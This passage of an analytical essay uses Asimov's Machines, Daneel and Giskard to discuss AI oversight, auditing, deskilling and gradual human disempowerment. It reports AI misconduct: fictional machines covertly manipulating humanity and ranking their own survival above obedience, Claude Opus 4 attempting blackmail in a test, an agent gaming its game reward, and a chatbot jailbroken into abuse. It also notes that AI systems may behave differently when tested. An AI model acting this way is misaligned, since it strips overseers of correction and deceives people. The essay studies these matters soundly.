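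Unlike Byerley, who follows computers while appearing to govern, Swift, Henderson and Jablonski secretly override a computer they appear to follow. Yet they are not effective overseers either. Swift has the power he needs and good intentions, but he decides by flipping a coin, which gives him no information. He also does not know that Henderson and Jablonski have been changing the numbers, so he can't tell whether his distrust is justified. Each man thinks he is correcting the system, but together they leave the computer with no influence on the decisions.

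Their secrecy also protects them. If Earth had lost, the public would probably have blamed Multivac, and the men could have said they had relied on the best computer available. In Detroit, the companies instead blamed the people using the system, which was also in the companies' interest.

In either story, an outsider cannot tell from the public record who is deciding. The public sees officials, a computer and decisions that seem to match the computer's advice. The same would be true of a benefits office whose staff agreed with their software 99% of the time. The staff might be approving recommendations unread, or checking every case and finding that the software is usually right. Some European guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but a quota of disagreements would only encourage staff to reject some good recommendations.

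Better records would help. If the government had kept the original data, Multivac's actual output and the final order, along with the reasons for any change, Swift's colleagues could have discovered his coin tosses. At the benefits office, the cases where the software is wrong are the informative ones, so a manager could slip in some files with known errors and see how many the staff catch. This would measure their attention directly, provided that nobody acts on the planted files.

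### Checking without checking everything

Officials can learn a great deal about whether a system works without understanding or reviewing every decision. They can check a random sample, commission an outside audit, or run a trial that leaves the system out of some decisions. Banks already detect fraud without recounting every transaction, and food inspectors check canned goods without tasting every can.

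Michigan's case shows how little work this can take. The state's later review found that 85% of the computer's fraud findings that no person had checked were wrong. If an official had picked 20 of these findings at random in the first month and compared each with the claimant's weekly pay, about 17 would have been wrong. This check would not have required inspecting the other 40,000 findings or knowing anything about programming.

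Finding rare errors requires much larger samples. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 200 has about an 18% chance of including at least one error, and it takes roughly 3,000 to raise the chance to 95%. Overseers can reduce the work by concentrating on doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses. But someone should still sample the automatic decisions, because a system can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

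Sampling works only if somebody can recognize a mistake. A pay slip can reveal one in a fraud case, but no document shows how much mercury Almaden should have produced. For problems like this, officials could let some mines, chosen at random, plan without the Machine for a year and compare their results with the others'. If the Machine's advice was good, the mines planning without it would do worse, but officials would learn how good the advice was, and some people would still know how to plan. On a smaller scale, staff can keep their judgment independent by recording their own view of a case before they see the computer's.

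Green wants governments to do much of this before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm. It would then test the system together with the people who will oversee it, starting with quick experiments on members of the public and then on practitioners. Next, it would publish its case and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the system, including whether their overrides differ by race.

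This answers most of the second step in the argument from "The Evitable Conflict", that nobody can check the advice. It works less well if the system can recognize a test and behave differently during it. The Machines would presumably know which mines were in the trial, since they track who follows their instructions. Monitoring real AI systems may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make frontier AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

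People can also learn from an audit what a system is doing and still not regain the power to change it. In Michigan, the state auditor's findings did not by themselves get anyone's money back. An agency can prepare by deciding what result would make it suspend the system, who would give the order and how staff would handle claims in the meantime. Byerley has no such plan, so even if he could prove Calvin right, he would still have to choose between keeping the Machines and running the world without them.

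## What is lost if the guidance is good

"The Evitable Conflict" ends before Byerley makes that choice. He tells Susan Calvin that if her theory is correct, the Society for Humanity was right and people have lost their say in their own future. She replies that they never had one, because they were always subject to the climate, the luck of war, and economic and social forces that nobody understood. She says the Machines now understand those forces and manage them for humanity's benefit. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because all conflict is at last avoidable, which is what "evitable" means in the title.

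### Calvin's argument

Much of what Calvin tells him is true. Nobody voted for the Depression of the 1930s, and no vote could have saved a farmer's crop from drought. If people never controlled such things, the Machines have taken nothing from them, and at least something that looks after their welfare is now in charge.

But people have slowly gained some say over impersonal forces by learning how they work, which is how the Dutch came to live below sea level and how vaccination rid the world of smallpox. A drought does not react when a farmer digs a well, whereas the Machines identify their critics and arrange for them to lose their jobs. Calvin treats having a say as all or nothing, so she overlooks that the Machines take away the chance of gaining more of it.

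She could answer that economic forces sometimes push back too. A company may move its profits abroad to avoid a new tax, for example. But it does so because the people who run it have their own interests, and other people can identify them, compete with them and close the loophole, none of which is possible with the Machines.

### The Zeroth Law

Asimov returned to Calvin's idea 35 years later in *Robots and Empire* (1985). Its main robots are Daneel, the humanlike detective of the earlier novels, and Giskard, who looks like a machine and can read and adjust people's minds. Elijah Baley told Daneel on his deathbed that one person's life is only a thread in the tapestry of humanity. Daneel turns this into the Zeroth Law: a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. The Zeroth Law ranks above the First Law, so a robot may injure a person when humanity's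 safety requires it.

Two men from the Spacer worlds, rich planets that people from Earth settled long ago, plan to make Earth's crust radioactive. Giskard could prevent this, but he lets it happen slowly. He reasons that people who have to leave Earth will settle the rest of the galaxy and that humanity will be better off. He can't be sure, though, and the doubt destroys his brain. Before he stops working, he gives Daneel his mental powers.

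A robot can see that a person is hurt, but it has to forecast centuries of history to know whether humanity is better off. Two equally capable robots could make opposite forecasts and both believe they were obeying the Law. The people of Earth had the most to lose if Giskard was wrong, and they never learned that anyone had made a decision.

Daneel then watches over humanity in secret for about 20,000 years. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), he serves under a human name as the galactic emperor's chief minister and steers the mathematician Hari Seldon toward a science that predicts how societies behave. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), he tells a few travelers that he found "humanity" too abstract to protect, so he helped create Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share a single mind, as a model for the whole galaxy. If the galaxy became a single organism, a robot could identify it and keep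 it from harm.

Daneel leaves the final decision to a human, Golan Trevize, who chooses Gaia's plan. The Machines never gave humans such a choice. But Trevize is one man choosing for everybody, from options that others have prepared, and hardly anyone else knows he is choosing.

### People whom machines look after

The Spacers have robots to do their work and can live for several centuries. They have few children, take few risks and have stopped settling new planets, and by the time of *The Caves of Steel* some of them realize that their worlds are stagnating. The Solarians of *The Naked Sun*, who own thousands of robots each, are the extreme case. When the travelers in *Foundation and Earth* land on Aurora, once the leading Spacer world, they find wild dogs and no people.

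The novels do not show that robots alone caused this, because someone with 300 years to live has more to lose from a dangerous voyage, with or without robots. But the robots draw that conclusion. Giskard wants Earth's emigrants to settle the galaxy without robots, and Daneel later hides from their descendants. People in the Galactic Empire do their own work and make their own discoveries, unaware that a robot is guiding their history.

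Asimov wrote about a narrower kind of decline in "The Feeling of Power" (1958). Earth is fighting a long war with computers that design other computers, and nobody can do arithmetic anymore. Myron Aub, a lowly technician, works out how to multiply on paper by studying old machines. Generals are delighted, because a missile with a person aboard would cost less than one with a computer. Aub is horrified and kills himself. At his funeral, a programmer multiplies nine by seven in his head and enjoys the feeling of power it gives him. The recovered skill makes him less dependent on the computers, but it also lets the military save money by putting people in missiles.

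In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive in a small town with orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They take over the cooking, the driving and the business of the main character, Underhill, who sells an inferior brand of robot. They lock away sharp tools and fit doors that only they can open. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. When people are unhappy, the robots operate on their brains. Sledge, who invented the robots to end war, tries to destroy the machine that controls them. He fails, and after the robots operate on him, he is cheerful and no longer believes that he invented anything. Underhill insists that he is happy too, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

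The daughter loses her reason to practice even though no robot forbids her to play, so a rule against coercion would not have protected it. Asking people how satisfied they are would also be an unreliable way to judge the robots, because the operations change how satisfied people feel.

### Skill, choice and standing

People in these stories lose skill, choice or standing. Skill is the ability to do something, or to judge whether a machine has done it well. Choice means having real options and picking among them for one's own reasons. Standing is a person's position in relation to those who have power over them, and people lose it when they cannot remove that power.

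Philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination explains why standing is different from choice. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave couldn't stop him. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything she likes, but she depends on his continued permission. For Pettit, power over people stops being domination when those people control it, whether or not the powerful are kind.

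A drought cannot dominate anyone in this sense, since it has no will for a farmer to depend on. Calvin misses this distinction in her answer to Byerley. The Machines pose a problem of domination because they rank their own survival, for humanity's sake, above obedience, whereas an ordinary robot's owner can tell it to stop.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that Pettit makes too much of power that nobody uses. In their view, freedom depends on how likely other people are to stop us from doing things, so a master who almost certainly won't interfere takes away very little freedom. This is a serious objection in Nora's case, though she must stay in her husband's favor, which rules out some of what she might do. It is a weaker defense of the Machines, because they have already acted against their opponents.

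| Story | Skill | Choice | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Feeling of Power" | Lost, then recovered | Mostly kept | Kept in relation to the computers |
| The Spacer worlds | Declining | Kept | Kept, since owners command their robots |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Partly kept | Reduced for critics | Lost |
| Daneel's Galactic Empire | Kept | Mostly kept | Lost |
| "With Folded Hands" | Going | Lost | Lost |

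Suppose people's lives improve and none of them notices the guidance. Losing a skill may then do them little harm as long as the machine works, unless they valued the skill for its own sake. The loss of choice is harder to assess, because a person can feel free while picking from a list that someone else has narrowed. People can also lose their standing completely without feeling any different, as they do in Daneel's empire.

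Many people would say that a loss can matter even if nobody feels it. They would rather have a faithful spouse, for example, than one whose affairs they never discover. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how well lives go, might disagree, but would still have a practical reason to care about standing. Daneel's subjects don't know that he exists or what he is aiming at, so if he made a terrible mistake, they could not find out about it, let alone correct him.

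### Do doctors lose skill?

Medicine offers some evidence on whether people lose skill when good machines help them. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so a standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can analyze the video and highlight possible polyps.

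*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives figures from a 2025 study in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues counted only examinations that doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 such examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterward, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for other differences.

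A drop of six percentage points could mean missed cancers. But the researchers did not assign AI at random, and their data covered only a few months in one country. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The reviewers looked for direct evidence of this kind of deskilling in medicine and found no other study.

A later Norwegian trial was more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

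| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Six doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often, and two about as often.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might be temporary, which would reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. But the trial could also have missed a lasting loss. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the final phase, and a year of practice may improve a beginner's skill enough to hide a decline.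 Doctors also judged polyp size by eye.

AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI worked better independently, though they studied only six endoscopists.

Patients could benefit from the software even if the Polish result holds up. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of the field, reports that randomized trials have consistently found more adenomas with AI, especially very small ones, though nobody yet knows whether this saves lives. Doctors' skill would still matter when the software was down and when someone needed to check whether it had started to miss things.

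### Handing choices to a chatbot

Choice is harder to measure than skill because a researcher has to know what a person really wanted. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

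Losing a skill does not necessarily count as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where they are and can go where they want. Asking for advice does not count either. The team looked for conversations with the *potential* to disempower people, such as those in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion, told them who was right in a quarrel, or wrote all their messages to a partner. A language model rated the potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

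- Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two problems were rarer, but each still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.
- In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% showed moderate or severe potential of some kind. For software development, the rate was under 1%.
- In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that a user had actually come to hold distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values.

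Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Evidently, people don't always object to handing over a choice when they do it. A company that trains its chatbot to earn approval may therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

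Most of these figures measure risk rather than harm, because the researchers saw single conversations and not what people did next. Someone who asks for a complete script may have thought hard about it beforehand. But a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never report it, so Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably a lower bound. The model's ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart. In the conversations that users had rated, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which might reflect changes in Claude or in who leaves ratings.

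Severe distortion of reality is rare, but if people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the study's rate implies that it occurs in about 76,000 of them. Most people in the study still made their own choices, at least within the conversation. Neither this research nor the work on endoscopists measured standing, which depends on who controls the machines that a whole society uses.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

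Standing is the main concern of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could lose its influence without any AI seizing power or even wanting it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems, such as economies, states and cultures, serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They vote, buy things and complain, and the systems also depend on their work and thought.
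3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will lose much of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward harmful behavior, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes the others worse. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that suit it.
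6. If the drift continues everywhere, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The first two steps are fairly easy to accept. A government that mistreats its workers risks strikes, lost taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire on their relatives. The fourth step is also plausible, since a firm that profits from addictive videos would presumably want a machine that makes more addictive ones.

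Most of the disagreement should be about the third step. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last few centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Some oil states fit this account, because rulers who can live on oil money have less reason to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it stayed a democracy. Rich countries also support pensioners, whose labor they no longer need, though pensioners vote and have working children who expect to grow old themselves. These cases suggest that people can keep their influence after they are no longer needed if they secure it beforehand.

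The sixth step is a large one. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have a shrinking share of wealth and influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Someone could accept the first five steps and expect only the relative kind.

The Machines care about humanity and deliberately protect their position, whereas in this scenario nobody needs to plan anything. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business to one that does not, and a government that insists on human officials falls behind its rivals. People would again be subject to the impersonal economic forces Calvin describes, but with fewer ways to influence them than before.

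### Would a peaceful decline be so bad?

The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks a smaller human share of power might not be a loss. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he opposes violent disempowerment but separates it from a peaceful kind, in which humans and AIs trade and live under the same laws while the human share of power shrinks. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost their dominance as a class while everyone else gained, but many of them stayed rich or got richer because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

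Barnett took the comparison from an essay with the opposite mood, Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Millidge points out that aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling the political system, and still lost their relative power. Barnett accepts this and asks why it was bad.

He also argues on moral grounds that, since people let children grow up, pursue their own goals and inherit the world, there is no good reason to refuse the same to an AI with a rich mind just because it is made of silicon. Pettit's theory gives this some support, because if robots had minds of the relevant kind, the Second Law would make every human their master, and a kind master would not be good enough for them either.

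Barnett made his case in the comments on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Ian Turner asked there what people could offer in trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as retirees do now. Turner replied that AIs would probably manage capital better, and so would eventually own all of it.

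Both could be right. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year on it, while AIs start with 1% and earn 10%, and nobody spends anything. AIs would own half after about a century, and after 200 years humans would own less than 1%. Yet human wealth would have grown more than 17,000-fold. That growth would help people buy things that factories can produce in any quantity. It would help much less with land and other things in fixed supply, because people would have to outbid the AIs for them.

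Turner also doubted that law could protect people, because chimpanzees could not have written laws to keep humans out of their forests. Barnett answers that the law already protects individuals, though each is far weaker than the rest of society combined. That is true, but citizens also help to make the law and can vote out those who abuse it. People whose share of power had fallen to "a very low level", as Barnett puts it, would be in Nora's position even if they were rich and safe, because they would have to hope that the AIs kept the law in force.

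Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett's essay, challenged the comparison with aristocrats. Aristocrats fell behind because other people earned wages. But anyone can copy an AI, so competition among the copies would drive their pay down to the cost of running them. AIs would have trouble getting rich, and the humans who owned them would collect the profits. If so, most people might have more to fear from a few very wealthy owners than from AIs.

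Others doubt that a peaceful decline would stay peaceful. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers it unlikely that humans would survive such a process for long. Kulveit later answered views like Barnett's more directly in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an October 2025 essay that mostly explains why people come to welcome the idea of AI replacing humanity. One commenter fairly objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyze opponents before answering them. But Kulveit also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that nobody has asked them to give that up. Kulveit adds that even if a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand control to AI, this would not justify the handovers that competition is likely to produce now.

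This last point separates two questions that Barnett's argument tends to treat as one: whether humanity should someday share power with AIs or yield it to them, and whether people get to make that decision. The aristocrats in Barnett's argument mostly did not get to decide.

### Resistance and the way back

In October 2026, CBS News brought the idea to a wider public with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, whose headline adds that the scenario "may be the hardest to stop". Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, questions this in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it down. In their scenario, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He finds this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight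 back. He expects conflict to change the course of AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

Recent events, such as New York City's vote to ban most pricing based on personal data, give him some support. But resistance also needs leverage. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that people whose work nobody needs cannot strike effectively, and that AI surveillance would make it harder for them to organize. If that is right, Jedlička's feedback may weaken over time, so the timing of any resistance matters a great deal. People also have to notice that there is something to resist. The Society for Humanity had a cause, members and money, but the Machines quietly undermined its members' careers one by one.

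Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a way to tell a worrying handover from an ordinary one. They accept that humanity could be permanently disempowered while it survives and even prospers. But however many decisions people delegate to AI, this happens only if people also lose every realistic means of taking those decisions back, such as the right to overrule the system, a replacement for it, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

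By this test, skill matters even when the machine is better. If a hospital's doctors can still find polyps on their own, it can drop its software supplier when the product gets worse or the price doubles. Otherwise it must accept whatever the supplier offers, though its patients may see no difference until the product gets worse or the price goes up.

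## Where the stories help and where they mislead

The reasons a hospital should be able to drop its software supplier are clear without a robot story. People who write about AI still turn to Asimov, but they draw conflicting lessons from him. Some find a case against needless fear, since his robots are mostly safe products that the public distrusts for bad reasons. Asimov drew this lesson himself when he wrote about the Frankenstein complex. Others find a warning about machines that rule quietly, as in the *Deseret News* essay. Still others think Asimov was making fun of the belief that rules can replace judgment.

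### Laws that nearly work

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, used the robot stories in a June 2025 *New Yorker* article to explain why it is so hard to make AI behave. His summary of the argument begins with two chatbots that misbehaved. In a safety test, researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. When they asked it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, Claude tried to blackmail him. The delivery company DPD had to shut down parts of a customer service chatbot after users got it to swear and to write a poem calling DPD useless.

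Developers usually train chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, and Newport thinks this is not so different from installing the Three Laws. Either way, someone sets limits in advance that work most of the time. Almost every plot in *I, Robot* comes from an unusual case that the limits don't fit. The robots puzzle and upset people, much as Claude and the DPD chatbot did, but they don't rebel. Newport concludes that it is easier to program humanlike behavior than humanlike ethics.

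In *Isaac Asimov's Critique of Algorithmic Thinking* (Social Science Space, 2025), the sociologist Robert Dingwall argues that Asimov's best-known work has had almost the opposite effect to the one he intended. Scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs admire Asimov for showing that rules can govern robots and that statistics can predict societies, but Dingwall thinks Asimov set up such worlds only to subvert them. Dingwall draws on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who held that every rule carries an unwritten "etcetera clause" because people have to work out from the situation how to apply it. For example, a person asked to "give me a hand" understands it as a request for help, while the robot in an old joke takes it literally and cuts off somebody's hand.

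Dingwall's largest example is psychohistory, Hari Seldon's science of prediction in the *Foundation* books. It works only for very large populations that do not know about the predictions. Seldon's recorded advice to later generations becomes useless when a mutant conqueror called the Mule appears, whom Seldon could not have predicted statistically. Dingwall sees similar overconfidence in people who think there is now enough data for language models to reveal the rules of social life.

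Dingwall's essay contains some evidence against this reading. It quotes Asimov in 1981 calling the Three Laws "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots", an odd claim for a satirist of rules, even though Asimov added that human beings are not always rational. The original trilogy also ends better for Seldon than Dingwall suggests. In *Second Foundation* (1953), a hidden group of psychologists stops the Mule and puts history back on Seldon's course. A reader could fairly conclude that prediction works as long as somebody secretly corrects the errors. Asimov probably believed in rules and enjoyed breaking them. His plots needed both a rule good enough to trust and a case where it fails, so admirers and skeptics of rules can both find support in his stories.

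### Care that leaves people helpless

In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Brian Christian (2025) comes closer to the worry about quiet rule, though he never mentions Asimov. He discusses other stories about machines that look after people. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in small rooms while a vast Machine feeds them, treats their illnesses and carries their conversations. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), an automatic house ties the children's shoes, and the son sees no point in learning to paint. In both stories, the machines meet people's needs but leave them less able to look after themselves or one another. Christian argues that a good carer, like a parent, accepts people as they are and also prepares them, as far as possible, to manage on their own.

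But he adds that a good carer sometimes has to refuse. The computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is frightening when it will not open the doors for an astronaut, but the nursery in "The Veldt" is frightening because it gives the children whatever they imagine, including lions. A machine that simply learned people's goals from their behavior would help a compulsive gambler keep gambling. Christian considers several grounds for refusing, such as what the person's future self would want or what is good for them whatever they want, but does not settle on one.

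The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" could appeal to either of these grounds to justify ruining a critic's career. But they fail Christian's other requirement, that a carer should want people to manage without it, because they treat their own survival as part of human welfare.

### What fiction does to the people who build AI

These disagreements matter outside literary criticism because engineers pay attention to fiction. In the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found that literature plays a part in what researchers study, why they enter the field, and how they form a community, explain their work, think about ethics and picture future societies.

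In Dillon's (2022) *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, one interviewee named Asimov's robot stories as a key influence on wanting to work in cognitive robotics, the closest real equivalent of Susan Calvin's job. A major research center in Britain named one communal area after Asimov and another after the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read both authors. Dillon points out that a shared reading list can also exclude people, especially if most of the books on it are by white Anglo-American men.

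Dillon found little support for the popular idea that engineers build what novelists invent. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, though he often gets credit for inventing it in a story. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did try to help build a space elevator from Clarke's fiction, and worked on the pulley for six months without success. Twenty interviews cannot show how common any of these influences is, or whether the researchers would have built something different if they had read other books. Dillon calls for larger studies.

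Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four matching pairs.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: having one's desires fulfilled | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
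| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us |

Whether a work is hopeful or fearful depends largely on who has control. Cave and Dihal argue that such hopes and fears can influence how people develop, use and regulate AI, even when they have little to do with the technology. "The Evitable Conflict" does not fit either category very well, because people have lost control, but the Machines never turn against humanity and the officials still have their jobs.

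The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. It suggests that such stories are unusual because films need bodies on the screen and plots need conflict, so storytellers prefer a humanlike robot that fights back. The report warns that talk of humanoid robots could overshadow existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, partly because these are harder to turn into a gripping story. Asimov had the same difficulty with "The Evitable Conflict", which consists mostly of officials talking in offices about canals and mercury and has never been made into a major film.

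Some workshop participants thought that fear of nuclear accidents had helped make researchers and engineers in that field attentive to safety, which is an argument against Asimov's impatience with fear. Fear can be useful in this way even when people exaggerate the danger.

In *Resistance is Futile* (2014), Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell read research on ubiquitous computing, the field that Mark Weiser founded, alongside five screen series made between 1963 and 1989. The series included *Star Trek*, *Doctor Who* and *Blake's 7*, and none was by Asimov. Dourish and Bell chose series that many of the researchers had grown up with. They wanted to see which questions came up in the fiction but were neglected in the research, and what was missing from both. They did not try to prove that watching television had changed anyone's designs.

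They noticed that the British series are full of forms to fill in and equipment that only half works. Researchers describing a future of helpful computers seldom mention such things, and they also said little about governments. In fiction, surveillance is generally one stable system, whereas the cameras in central London belong to many organizations and some of the equipment is old. The Machines can mislead readers in the same way, because they work together on a single plan. A real job applicant may pass through a job site's ranking, a software company's screening tool and an employer's own settings, and nobody may have planned the combined result.

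### Trained tendencies

Asimov's robots have the Three Laws built in, but developers have to train real AI to behave the way they want. Christian describes three methods they have used.

In reinforcement learning, a person writes a formula that awards points, and the program learns by trial and error to score as many as it can. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the points it earned in the game, expecting it to learn to race well. Instead, the boat left the course for a harbor where bonus items kept reappearing and drove around in circles there indefinitely. This looks much like Speedy's circling on Mercury, but Speedy circled because two Laws conflicted, whereas the program was only trying to score points and circling was the best way it had found to do so.

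In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers people's goals from their behavior and adopts those goals as its own. Researchers at Stanford University used this method to teach a model helicopter to perform stunts by observing expert pilots. The method is less useful for tasks that nobody can demonstrate.

People can often recognize good work that they can neither demonstrate nor define, and reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on this. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of the robot moving and picked the one that looked slightly more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, which took about an hour, the robot could do one. For chatbots, paid raters choose between pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answers the raters will like, and the chatbot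 learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. Christian compares the outcome to whatever a focus group would approve of most.

A chatbot trained this way has tendencies rather than laws like those of Asimov's robots. It may refuse nearly every request to help build a bomb, but it has no First Law from which Calvin could predict its behavior in a situation unlike any in its training. She trusted a robot mayor because she knew the rules beforehand. Some developers have narrowed the gap by writing principles down. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI, but these guide the training without guaranteeing the result. Newport's comparison needs the "squinting" he admits to here. He is right that both approaches fail in unusual cases, but in Asimov's stories a clever person can usually find out why by the end.

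Real models also learn from human writing, which includes stories about robots. A commenter on Newport's post suggested this might help explain the blackmail, because people write about the few assistants who betray their bosses and never about the millions who don't. Nobody in the discussion tested the idea. If it is right, fiction can influence AI even when the engineers haven't read it. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dillon asks which novels people are choosing to teach AI about morality.

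### Many makers

U.S. Robots is not always careful, as "Little Lost Robot" shows. But because it makes nearly all the robots, its decision to install the Three Laws protects nearly everyone. Calvin can also change practice across the whole industry by persuading her employers.

Many companies now build AI, and they need customers. OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that it had more than 50 million subscribers and that, within six weeks, an advertising trial was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $100 million. Advertisers pay for attention and sales, so a company that depends on them has a reason to keep people using its product and to influence what they buy. Its chatbot might recommend the wrong mattress to earn a commission, for example. Asimov's Machines harm some people for the sake of humanity, but they have no commercial motive, and the story offers little help in recognizing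 one.

Competition gives users some protection that Byerley lacks. Someone who distrusts one chatbot can try another, and CTV News reports that OpenAI passed one billion active users later than it had hoped while facing stronger rivals. But a company that delays a product to make it safer may lose customers to one that does not. And once other people have downloaded copies of a model, a company cannot recall it as U.S. Robots recalls its old robots. This is a good reason to write laws for companies instead of robots, as Balkin and Pasquale propose, because a rule that only the most careful company follows would not change other companies' products.

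### AI that arrived loudly

Asimov's unnoticed machines are most misleading as a guide to how AI has reached the public. The best-known AI of the 2020s came with a name, a chat window and enormous publicity. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users of the company's products. Almost all of them must know they are using AI when they open ChatGPT.

AI was also a prominent issue in the US elections of November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates from both parties who campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had apparently not decided many votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. Still, the public hears about AI in campaign speeches,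 and most people tell Pew that it is moving too fast, so AI is not going unnoticed as the robot birds do.

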